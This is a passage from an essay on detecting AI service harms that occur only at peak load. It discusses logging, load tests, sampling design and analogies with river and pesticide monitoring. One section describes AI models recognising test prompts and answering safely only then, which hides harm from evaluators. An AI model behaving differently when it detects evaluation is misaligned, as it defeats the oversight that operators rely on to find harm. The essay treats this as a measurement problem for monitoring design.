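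The bounds also weaken comparisons between peaks and normal hours. If the operator loses 1% of its normal-hour records and finds no harm in the rest, the normal-hour rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%. That range overlaps with the peak range, so the operator can't conclude from these records alone that the harm is more common in peaks.

If the losses were random, 0.5% is a fair estimate of the peak rate, but randomness is doubtful if one overload causes both the harm and the losses. On the invented service, the filter fails to screen half of peak responses, and 1% of the unscreened responses are harmful. Suppose the logging system fails at the same busy moments as the filter, and so loses half of the unscreened responses' records but only a tenth of the others. It then loses 30% of all records, and the harm rate among the surviving records is 0.36%, although the true rate is 0.5%.

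Other evidence can narrow the range more safely. If the filter catches every harmful response it screens, and its log shows that it screened four-fifths of the missing responses, the upper bound falls from 30.35% to 6.35%. The operator might also recover some of the missing conversations from another company that handled them. If a random sample of 500 missing responses were all harmless, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the harm rate among the missing responses at 0.6%. The upper bound for all peak responses would then be about 0.53%. Reading those 500 takes 17 hours and would narrow the range far more than reading thousands more of the surviving records.

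### Keeping records through a peak

An operator has to count its lost records before it can calculate any of these bounds. A counter where requests enter the service needs very little capacity, and subtracting the number of stored records from its total gives the number lost. The operator also needs a separate label for responses that a filter or judge never finished checking. Azure OpenAI's filter adds an error message to unscreened responses, and an operator that stores this message can use it as that label and count those responses hour by hour.

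Coverage figures should be broken down by load level. If the invented service keeps every record from normal hours but loses 30% of its peak records, it still keeps 99% of the month's records, so a manager who saw only the monthly figure would have no reason to worry.

Reserving enough capacity to judge every peak response would be expensive, because a judge able to handle 40,000 responses an hour would be busy only about 26% of the time over the month. Reserving enough to record and label every response in a small random sample is much cheaper. A complete sample of 250 responses from each peak hour is only 0.6% of peak traffic, but it has a 99.9% chance of including a harmful response. It also gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.36 percentage points, whereas losing 30% of the records leaves a 30-point range of possible rates. The reserved capacity needs its own network path and storage,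 or it may fail along with everything else, as AWS's monitoring did.

The operator can also store responses first and judge them later. Dapper does roughly this, writing traces to each machine's own disk before collecting them. Suppose a judge on the invented service can label 20,000 responses an hour. After a two-hour peak, 40,000 responses are still unlabeled, taking up about 400 megabytes at 10 kilobytes each. Once traffic returns to normal, the judge needs another four hours to catch up. Any rolling buffer or deletion rule therefore has to keep records for longer than the backlog lasts, which increases the privacy risk. Late labels also can't help staff shorten the current peak, so it makes sense to judge the reserved sample at once and the rest later.

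### Replaying traffic at high load

Operators can find out whether these measures work before a peak by load testing the service and its monitoring together. The safest way is to replay stored prompts on a copy of the service, like the one needed to compare answers to the same prompts at low and high load.

The tester could hold concurrency constant, which is the number of requests in progress at once. By Little's law, average concurrency equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request takes. If answers take nine seconds, the invented service's peak rate of 40,000 requests an hour means about 100 requests in progress, and its normal rate means 25. A tester could replay prompts with 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 requests in progress and have reviewers read 600 random answers from each level. That would use the whole monthly budget of 3,000 reviews. At any level where 0.5% of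 answers were harmful, the reviewers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. The results would also show roughly the concurrency at which the harm begins.

Controlled concurrency is useful for repeating the same conditions, but it can't show how a queue grows. If answers slow to 36 seconds, a tester that keeps 100 requests in progress will send only 10,000 an hour, the same as in a normal hour, while real users would still send 40,000. To reproduce the surge, the tester has to send requests at the peak rate however slowly the answers arrive. The test also has to last long enough for queues to build and logs to fill up. With 100 requests in progress at nine seconds each, 600 prompts take less than a minute, so it is better to run the load for two hours and review a random sample.

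Checking the monitoring requires cases with a known answer, so staff could plant 200 known harmful responses among the ordinary ones on the copy and count how many reach the reviewers. If 140 do, the monitoring catches about 70% of such cases at that load, with a margin of error of about six points. Running the same test at normal load would show how much of the loss comes from the peak. Google put Dapper's collecting program through a heavy load test, where it used no more than 0.3% of one processor core. That is good evidence that the program didn't burden the service, but the published results don't include the number of records it lost.

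### Tests on live traffic and rehearsed surges

A copy may differ from the real service in ways nobody has noticed, so an operator may also want to overload a small part of the live system. Suppose the invented service runs on ten equal groups of servers. Switching off three-quarters of the servers in one group during a normal hour puts that group under the same strain as a fourfold rise in traffic. If 0.5% of the overloaded servers' responses are harmful, the group's 1,000 requests in that hour will produce about five harmful responses. The operator would probably find the problem, but the test would expose users to harm they would otherwise have avoided.

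Sending copies of live requests to the overloaded group and discarding its answers removes most of that risk, because users get their answers from the other servers. The operator must still protect the copied conversations and prevent an AI agent from making the same purchase twice. Neither version of the test puts much strain on parts that all the groups share. On the invented service, the harm comes from a safety filter that can handle 20,000 responses an hour. During the test, the filter would receive only about 10,000, or 11,000 with the copies, so the test would not reveal the harm.

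A rehearsed surge can test both the shared parts and the staff. The operator adds artificial requests to the real ones until the whole service reaches peak load, while reviewers, engineers and helpline staff respond as they would in an emergency. This is the most realistic of the three tests and the most dangerous. Adding 30,000 artificial requests to a normal hour on the invented service would put 10,000 real requests through an overloaded system, and about 50 of them would get harmful responses. Blocking unscreened answers during the rehearsal would prevent those harms, but half of the real users would get a refusal. The operator also needs to tag the artificial requests, or they will distort the harm rate and could set off real actions, such as calls to emergency services.

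Every live test needs a rule for stopping it. Waiting for reviewers to confirm a harmful response could take hours, so it is safer to stop the test automatically when filter timeouts or queue length reach a set limit. The controls for stopping the test must also work during an overload. In the 2021 outage, congestion impaired AWS's monitoring and deployment software, which slowed the repair. Stopping the test may not end the overload if retries keep the queue full.

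Load tests are weakest at reproducing how people behave in a real crisis. Frightened users may resend a question, rephrase it or ask about an event that no stored prompt mentions, and they may act on a bad answer before they see a correction. A tester can add artificial retries but has to guess how many. Martin Thompson, a software engineer, argued in a reply to Tene that correcting test results after a stall by filling in the missing delays still makes the system look too good, because the requests that the tester never sent would have added to the load and the system might have collapsed.

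Parts that pass their own tests can also fail in a combination that nobody tried. AWS said its software had "well tested" ways of reducing traffic during congestion, and the code had been in use for years. But the surge triggered behaviour the company had not seen before, and the software failed to reduce its traffic.

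## Where the comparison with river sampling holds and fails

Finding a harm that occurs only at peak load resembles sampling a river during storms. Storms take up little of the year but can carry much of a river's yearly sediment and pollution, and someone who samples on the first of every month may miss them all. Hydrologists can rarely create a storm on demand, so they have spent decades working out how to sample storms when they come.

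The two problems even share a formula. Aulenbach and Hooper (2006), in *The composite method*, write the amount of a substance that a river carries past a point as

$$T = \int C(t)\,Q(t)\,dt,$$

where $Q(t)$ is the flow and $C(t)$ the concentration. (Hydrologists call $T$ a "load". To avoid confusion, "load" here keeps its meaning of demand relative to capacity.) On an AI service, requests per hour take the place of flow and the harm rate takes the place of concentration, so $T$ becomes the number of harmful responses.

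Suppose a river floods for 1% of the year, and both its flow and its sediment concentration are then 20 times their normal level. The floods carry 17% of the year's water but 80% of its sediment. Twelve samples taken at random times have an 89% chance of missing every flood. If they do, multiplying their average concentration by the year's flow gives only a quarter of the true sediment total. Errors on real rivers can also be large. A conference abstract, *Influence of sampling time and frequency on estimates of sediment loads*, reports that monthly sampling consistently underestimated sediment totals, by up to 50%.

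### Storm samples in eight small streams

The obvious remedy is to add samples during storms. Robertson and Roerish (1999) tested this in *Influence of various water quality sampling strategies on load estimates for small streams*, using unusually detailed records from eight small streams. For each strategy, they estimated the yearly total from only the samples it would have collected, then compared that estimate with the total from all the data. The streams were in farming areas of Wisconsin, and seven of the ten strategies added storm samples to a fixed timetable, according to King and Harmel (2003) in *Considerations in Selecting a Water Quality Sampling Strategy*.

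Monthly sampling plus storm samples worked best for one-year studies. For studies of two years or more, sampling twice a month on a fixed timetable gave the least biased and most precise totals. Even the best strategy had a median error of about 30%.

When the sampling team consistently took the storm samples early in a storm, the estimated totals were too high. Early water is often the dirtiest because the first runoff washes away loose material, which hydrologists call the first flush. In one storm on the Illinois River in Arkansas, more than half of the suspended solids passed in the first 20% of the water (Soerens and Nelson, 2000, *Investigation of Optimum Sample Number and Timing for Determining Pollution Loads*), so the concentration in that water was more than 2.5 times the storm's average. A team that sampled only the early water and applied its concentration to the whole storm would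 overestimate the total by the same factor.

An AI operator could make this mistake too. In the earlier example, the service produces all of a peak's 400 harmful responses in the first ten minutes, when the harm rate is 6%. Applying that rate to all 80,000 requests in the peak would give 4,800 harmful responses, 12 times the actual number. A trigger that starts sampling after those ten minutes would instead miss all 400.

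In *Influence of different temporal sampling strategies*, Robertson (2003) again used eight small Wisconsin streams. Monthly sampling plus storm samples was still the best strategy for one-year totals, although it overestimated them by 25 to 50%. With an error of that size, the invented service's 1,200 harmful responses would be estimated as 1,500 to 1,800. Twice-monthly sampling was again best for totals over two to three years, probably because a fixed schedule catches some storms by chance over a longer study, whereas storm samples always taken early in the storm stay biased however many there are.

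### Random sampling during storms

The Wisconsin estimates used regression to predict concentration from flow. If the samples come from an unrepresentative part of each storm, the prediction is wrong for the rest of the storm. Thomas (1991) argues in *Systematic sampling for suspended sediment* that only samples taken with known probabilities can ensure objective estimates of totals and their uncertainty, and that many common methods have an unknown bias.

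Thomas had already designed such a method, "selection at list time" (SALT), described in *Estimating total suspended sediment yield with probability sampling* (1985). A small battery-powered computer reads the water level, estimates how much sediment is passing, and makes the chance of taking a sample proportional to that estimate. High flows therefore get more samples, and because the sampling probabilities are known, the estimated total is unbiased. On real data with a known total, SALT's estimate came within 1%, while a standard method based on flow fell about 51% short on average.

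An unbiased method can still be imprecise. *A comparison of selection at list time and time-stratified sampling* (Thomas and Lewis, 1993) compared SALT with a design that divides each storm into short periods and samples at random within each. In data from five storms, SALT's relative error was 1.4 to 7.7 times that of the other design. Since error usually falls with the square root of the number of samples, SALT would have needed about 2 to 59 times as many samples to match it. The difficulty with SALT was finding a measurement that predicted sediment well in all conditions. *An evaluation of flow-stratified sampling for estimating suspended sediment loads* (Thomas and Lewis, 1995) added a third design, which samples at random within each level of flow.

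| Design | What decides the sampling | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | Predicted sediment | Totals over long periods with storms of different sizes | Few samples in small storms |
| Time-stratified | Short periods within a storm | The total for a single storm | Less precise in long storms with several peaks |
| Flow-stratified | Level of flow | Long storms with several peaks | Brief flow levels may get no samples |

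Each design has a counterpart in AI monitoring. SALT is a form of importance sampling that uses predicted sediment where AI monitoring would use a judge's score. Flow-stratified sampling corresponds to stratifying by load. Time-stratified sampling would correspond to reviewing a few random responses from every ten minutes of a peak.

The gains may be much smaller for AI, however. Time-stratified sampling is precise when the amount of sediment passing varies little within each period. A response is either harmful or harmless, so outcomes vary within a period even if the harm rate is constant. If all 400 harmful responses in the peak occur in its first ten minutes, reading 480 responses at random estimates that total with a standard error of about 258. Reading 40 from each of the twelve ten-minute periods lowers the error only to about 250, though it does show when the harm occurred.

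A hydrologist learns far more from one bottle of water than an AI operator learns from one response. Lewis (1996), in *Turbidity-controlled suspended sediment sampling for runoff-event load estimation*, reports that about 20 time-stratified samples generally keep the standard error of a storm's total sediment load below 10%. To measure a 0.5% harm rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate, reviewers would need to read about 19,900 responses, roughly a thousand times as many.

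An AI operator can improve its sample without reading more responses by checking one request in every thousand instead of sampling at fixed times, because busy hours then contribute more responses. The river equivalent is to take a sample after every fixed volume of water. King and Harmel simulated 45 strategies on flow records from 300 US storms and found that, for the same number of samples, sampling by volume gave smaller errors than sampling at fixed times. (They assumed that concentration followed flow perfectly, either rising or falling with it, so real errors would differ.) But on the invented service, checking one request in every thousand gives only 98 peak responses in 3,000, which is usually too few to find the harm.

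### The argument from rivers

The case for applying river methods to AI systems rests on five premises:

1. The aim is to estimate a yearly total.
2. Instruments measure flow continuously, and flow predicts concentration.
3. The river does not react to being sampled.
4. Past storms resemble future ones.
5. Laboratories measure each sample with a known error.

None of the five premises holds fully for AI systems, but some of the failures are easy to work around. If all five held, an operator could adopt the hydrologists' schedules almost unchanged.

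### Totals and peak rates

For a river, the total amount of a pollutant is often the right quantity to estimate. US regulators, for example, limit how much of a pollutant a water body may receive. An AI operator may also want to estimate total harm, for instance to decide whether a new safeguard is worth its cost.

The objection is that a total doesn't show who bears the risk. On the invented service, a request made during a peak is about 31 times as likely to get a harmful response as the average request that month. An operator may also need to know only whether the harm occurs at all, or how bad the worst peak was, and can't learn either from the yearly total.

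River research partly covers this problem, because hydrologists don't always want totals either. Robertson found that the best way to estimate average concentrations was to sample at fixed intervals as often as the budget allowed, but that any strategy with samples at or before peak flow was best for estimating the maximum. Looking for a peak-only harm is more like estimating a maximum, so an operator has even more reason to sample peaks than someone estimating a total. The result that favours a twice-monthly timetable doesn't transfer, because it applies to totals and long-run averages.

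### Flow as a predictor

Measuring a river's flow costs less than measuring what the water contains. At the research basin near Atlanta that Aulenbach and Hooper studied, instruments recorded flow at least every five minutes for eight years, producing more than 800,000 readings. Over the same period, staff and automatic samplers collected 1,923 water samples. Similarly, AI services count every request but review few responses.

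Even in rivers, flow predicts concentration less well than the premise suggests. Harmel and King (2005), in *Uncertainty in Measured Sediment and Nutrient Flux in Runoff from Small Agricultural Watersheds*, measured how closely concentrations followed flow during storms in two small Texas watersheds. The average correlations were 0.33 and 0.56 for sediment, and −0.31 and −0.13 for nitrate, which tended to become more dilute as flow rose.

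Harm on an AI service could be diluted in the same way. Suppose an automated attack causes ten harmful responses an hour, regardless of load. If the service handles 10,000 requests in a normal hour and 40,000 in a peak hour, the harm rate is 0.1% in normal hours and 0.025% in peaks. A sampling schedule built around peaks would concentrate on the hours with the lowest harm rate. Without published harm rates by load, an operator cannot assume that the rate rises in peaks.

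Hydrologists have responded by looking for better predictors of sediment than flow. Lewis used turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, which a sensor in the stream can measure continuously. In simulations based on five storms in a small Californian stream, the system took a sample whenever turbidity crossed one of several thresholds. With 4 to 11 samples per storm on average, estimates of total sediment based on turbidity had errors of 1.9 to 7.7%, compared with 8.8 to 23.2% when the same samples were used with flow instead. Lewis (2003) adds that a continuous turbidity record can reveal pulses of sediment unrelated to flow. For AI, the equivalent is to monitor something more closely related to the harm than traffic is, such as filter timeouts.

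Lewis also set more thresholds for falling turbidity than for rising turbidity. Early water is often the dirtiest, but on average 75% of the sediment in these storms passed while turbidity was falling, because that phase lasted so long. An AI operator that expects a backlog could likewise set thresholds for when the queue is shrinking, for example by drawing a new batch of responses each time it halves.

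A trigger can also respond to the cause instead of its effects. In a German orchard ditch, samples taken after farmers had sprayed pesticide worked better than a widely used alternative, according to *Specifics and challenges of assessing exposure and effects of pesticides in small water bodies*. Changes to an AI service could likewise trigger monitoring. The sharp rise in misrouted Claude requests in August 2025 followed a load-balancing change, and engineers know when they make such a change, regardless of traffic.

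### Reaction to being observed

Sampling a river does not make its water cleaner. A factory upstream might hold back its waste on a known sampling day, but sampling at random times largely solves that problem.

Unlike rivers, AI models sometimes recognise tests and may behave differently during them, as Rao and colleagues noted. Testing at random times doesn't help if a model can recognise a test from the content of the prompt. Suppose a model on the invented service recognised half of all test prompts and always answered those safely. The harm rate measured in peaks would then be 0.25% instead of 0.5%, and the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding the harm would double from about 600 to 1,200. If the model recognised every test prompt and answered safely, testing would never reveal the harm.

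Sampling real responses from stored traffic mostly avoids the problem, because reading an answer later cannot change it. A model might still behave better if it had learned that operators read its conversations, but it would do so in peak and normal hours alike, so a comparison between the two would probably still be fair. The premise therefore fails for test prompts but more or less holds for stored traffic, which is a good reason to base estimates on it where privacy rules allow.

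Operators can also check whether a model detects test prompts by comparing its harm rates on tests and real requests at the same load. A lower rate on the tests would suggest that it does, but wouldn't prove it, since the two groups may contain different questions. Replaying real prompts as tests reduces that difference, but a model might still detect something artificial about them, such as an old date.

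### Past storms as a guide

A hydrologist who combines several years of data assumes that the stream stays roughly the same, but even the relation between turbidity and sediment can shift from one storm to the next. When Lewis estimated the sediment in a storm from data on other storms, the result differed from the estimate based on the storm's own data by between less than 1% and 250%.

The order of storms also matters. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in spatio-temporal stream network sensor data* (Santos-Fernandez, Ver Hoef and colleagues, 2024) describes this for the Herbert River in Australia. At the start of the wet season, even small flows carry high concentrations of sediment or nutrients. After many rainfalls, little loose sediment may be left, so higher flows no longer bring higher concentrations.

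AI systems can change much faster than a riverbed, and for reasons unrelated to earlier peaks. In August 2025, Anthropic's service acquired a routing bug, a faulty server setting and a load-balancing change, and OpenAI reported changes to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. These isolated disclosures give only a minimum for how often providers change their systems. If the invented service changed once a month, each version would go through about three peaks. Three harmless peaks are weak evidence about the fourth, and a two-year study would combine results from 24 versions.

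Hydrologists deal with the differences between storms by sampling each one. Aulenbach and Hooper also use flow and season to predict the concentration between samples, then adjust the prediction to pass through every measured value. In tests on their Atlanta data, the bias over eight years was under 1%. They tested two substances in one heavily sampled basin, so the bias may be larger at other sites.

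An AI operator could similarly use earlier peaks to decide where to look, then correct the estimate with fresh reviews from the current peak. It should also store the system's version and settings with each sampled response, so that it can combine peaks from before and after a change only when the change seems irrelevant. For instance, a new language model does not change how many responses a separate safety filter can screen in an hour, so evidence that the filter times out at a given load would remain useful. But the operator would need to measure again what share of unfiltered answers are harmful.

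### Measurement error

A water laboratory can measure its precision by repeatedly testing reference samples of known composition. For the Atlanta data, the results of these tests had a standard deviation of 2.2% of the average for alkalinity and 2.8 to 5.5% for chloride. These errors are negligible compared with the variation between storms.

Harm is harder to measure than the contents of a river sample, because two reviewers may disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, and an automated judge may err more often when load peaks. An AI operator can create reference samples by mixing responses whose labels are already agreed into the reviewers' ordinary work. The operator can then measure how often reviewers and judges miss known kinds of harm, but not how often they would miss a kind nobody has thought of.

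River instruments also go wrong more often than the laboratory figures suggest. Santos-Fernandez and colleagues took readings every 30 minutes from ten water-quality sensors. Specialists classed about 8% of the sediment readings as technical faults, mostly slow drift. The sensors were also out of the water for almost 13% of the readings. In Lewis's study, sediment partly blocked the intake hose of one of three automatic samplers, which lowered its measured concentrations. The fault was visible when he plotted the samples against the separate turbidity record. A second, independent measurement of the same thing can expose a failing AI judge in the same way.

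### Whole records and artificial peaks

An AI operator can keep every request and response, whereas river monitors cannot go back to water they did not sample. At 10 kilobytes per request and its response, the invented service's 240,000 peak requests take up 2.4 gigabytes and the whole month's traffic takes up about 74 gigabytes, so privacy is a much greater obstacle than storage.

An operator that keeps whole records avoids several of the hydrologists' difficulties. SALT needs a good predictor of sediment before the storm, whereas the operator can choose its predictor afterwards and draw a second sample if the first choice was poor. Thomas and Lewis found that dividing a flow level into smaller ones after sampling could make an estimate more precise, but they could not take more samples of water that had already flowed past. An operator can also reread old responses when it learns of a new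 kind of harm.

With stored records, an operator can also repeat Robertson and Roerish's experiment on an AI service. The operator would take a complete month, work out which responses each proposed schedule would have selected, and compare the results. Reviewing all 240,000 peak responses would take 8,000 hours. But if the records show whether the safety filter ran on each response, the operator can use that as the label and test every schedule without anyone reading the responses. The comparison would show which schedules would have caught the timeouts, but not which would have caught harms with other causes.

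An AI operator can also create load peaks. Lewis had to wait for rain, and his instruments recorded seven storms in 1994 and 1995, two of them too small for his simulations. An operator could run seven load tests in a week, with the same prompts each time, to test whether load causes the harm. Hydrologists can seldom run a similar controlled test with natural storms.

### Brief toxic exposure

Pesticides may be a closer parallel to peak-only harm than yearly sediment totals. Rain washes them off fields in short pulses that can harm stream life within hours or days, so a low yearly average does not show that a stream is safe. European water standards therefore include both annual averages and maximum acceptable concentrations. An AI operator could also set two limits. The invented service's harm rate for the month is 0.016%, which would meet a monthly limit of 0.02%, but its rate at peak load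 would be five times a peak limit of 0.1%.

A large German study provides the best evidence on how much routine sampling misses. Weisner's doctoral thesis on the project, *The "Kleingewässer-Monitoring" (KgM)* (2022), describes more than 1,000 water samples from 124 streams in 2018 and 2019. The researchers took ordinary "grab" samples by hand and installed automatic samplers that started when the water rose. *Pesticides threaten vulnerable invertebrates in streams*, an account of the main paper by Liess and colleagues, reports that pesticide exposure was up to ten times higher in the automatic samples than in the grab samples from the same location. A press release from PEER, *Small streams in agricultural ecosystems are heavily polluted with pesticides*, leaves out "up to", which makes the largest difference sound typical.

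Concentrations exceeded regulatory limits in about 80% of the agricultural streams. By contrast, *Large scale risks from agricultural pesticides in small streams* used existing government data and found that 26% of streams exceeded risk thresholds. Szöcs and colleagues thought the true situation was probably worse, because the sampling was not designed to catch short episodes. The gap between 26% and 80% can't be attributed to event-driven sampling alone, because the studies covered different streams and may have tested for different chemicals.

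Weisner's thesis, which makes a more direct comparison, concludes that official monitoring overlooked more than half of the streams at risk and about three-quarters of the critical pesticides. It attributes this to the sampling method, the authorities' choice of which pesticides to measure, and how they judge the effects. An AI operator could likewise sample every peak and still miss a harm because its reviewers were not looking for it. The German Environment Agency's report on the project, *Umsetzung des Nationalen Aktionsplans zur nachhaltigen Anwendung von Pflanzenschutzmitteln* (2022), confirms that the sampling method mattered. It found that the event samples contained high concentrations that regular grab sampling would not have detected.

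A later reanalysis complicates the case for sampling only during events. Nguyen, Schreiner and Schäfer used data from 101 of the streams in a preprint, *Robustness of pesticide and other environmental stressors*. (Schreiner and Schäfer also co-authored the main paper.) Event samples were often more toxic, but grab samples were more toxic at 29 streams. This is probably because some pesticides enter a stream continuously, for instance from groundwater, and are less diluted when the water is low. Grab samples were also more closely associated than event samples with damage to the streams' insects and other invertebrates. Combining both kinds of sample gave the strongest association, but even then pesticide toxicity explained only about 36% of the variation between streams.

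These results support sampling an AI service at random as well as during its peaks. *Pesticide dynamics in three small agricultural creeks in Hesse, Germany* suggests that sampling should also continue after the first surge. In the creeks, most high pesticide concentrations occurred within two hours of the start of sampling, but some of the pesticides' breakdown products mainly increased later.

The parallel with toxic exposure is also weak because users of an AI service do not share a dose. An insect in a stream is exposed to the whole pulse, and the damage depends on how much it absorbs. In an AI service with a harm rate of 0.5%, about one request in 200 gets a harmful response and the others get none, so no rate above zero is safe for everyone. Setting a peak limit for an AI service therefore means deciding how many people it is acceptable to harm, whereas a limit for a stream can at least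 aim for a level that harms almost nothing.

Pesticide regulators mostly assess one substance at a time, and Weisner's thesis estimates that this understates the risk from mixtures by a factor of about 3.2 in realistic worst cases. An AI operator that sets a separate limit for each kind of harm could make a similar mistake. If ten kinds of harm each affected 0.05% of peak responses, each would be within a limit of 0.1%, but together they could affect 0.5%.
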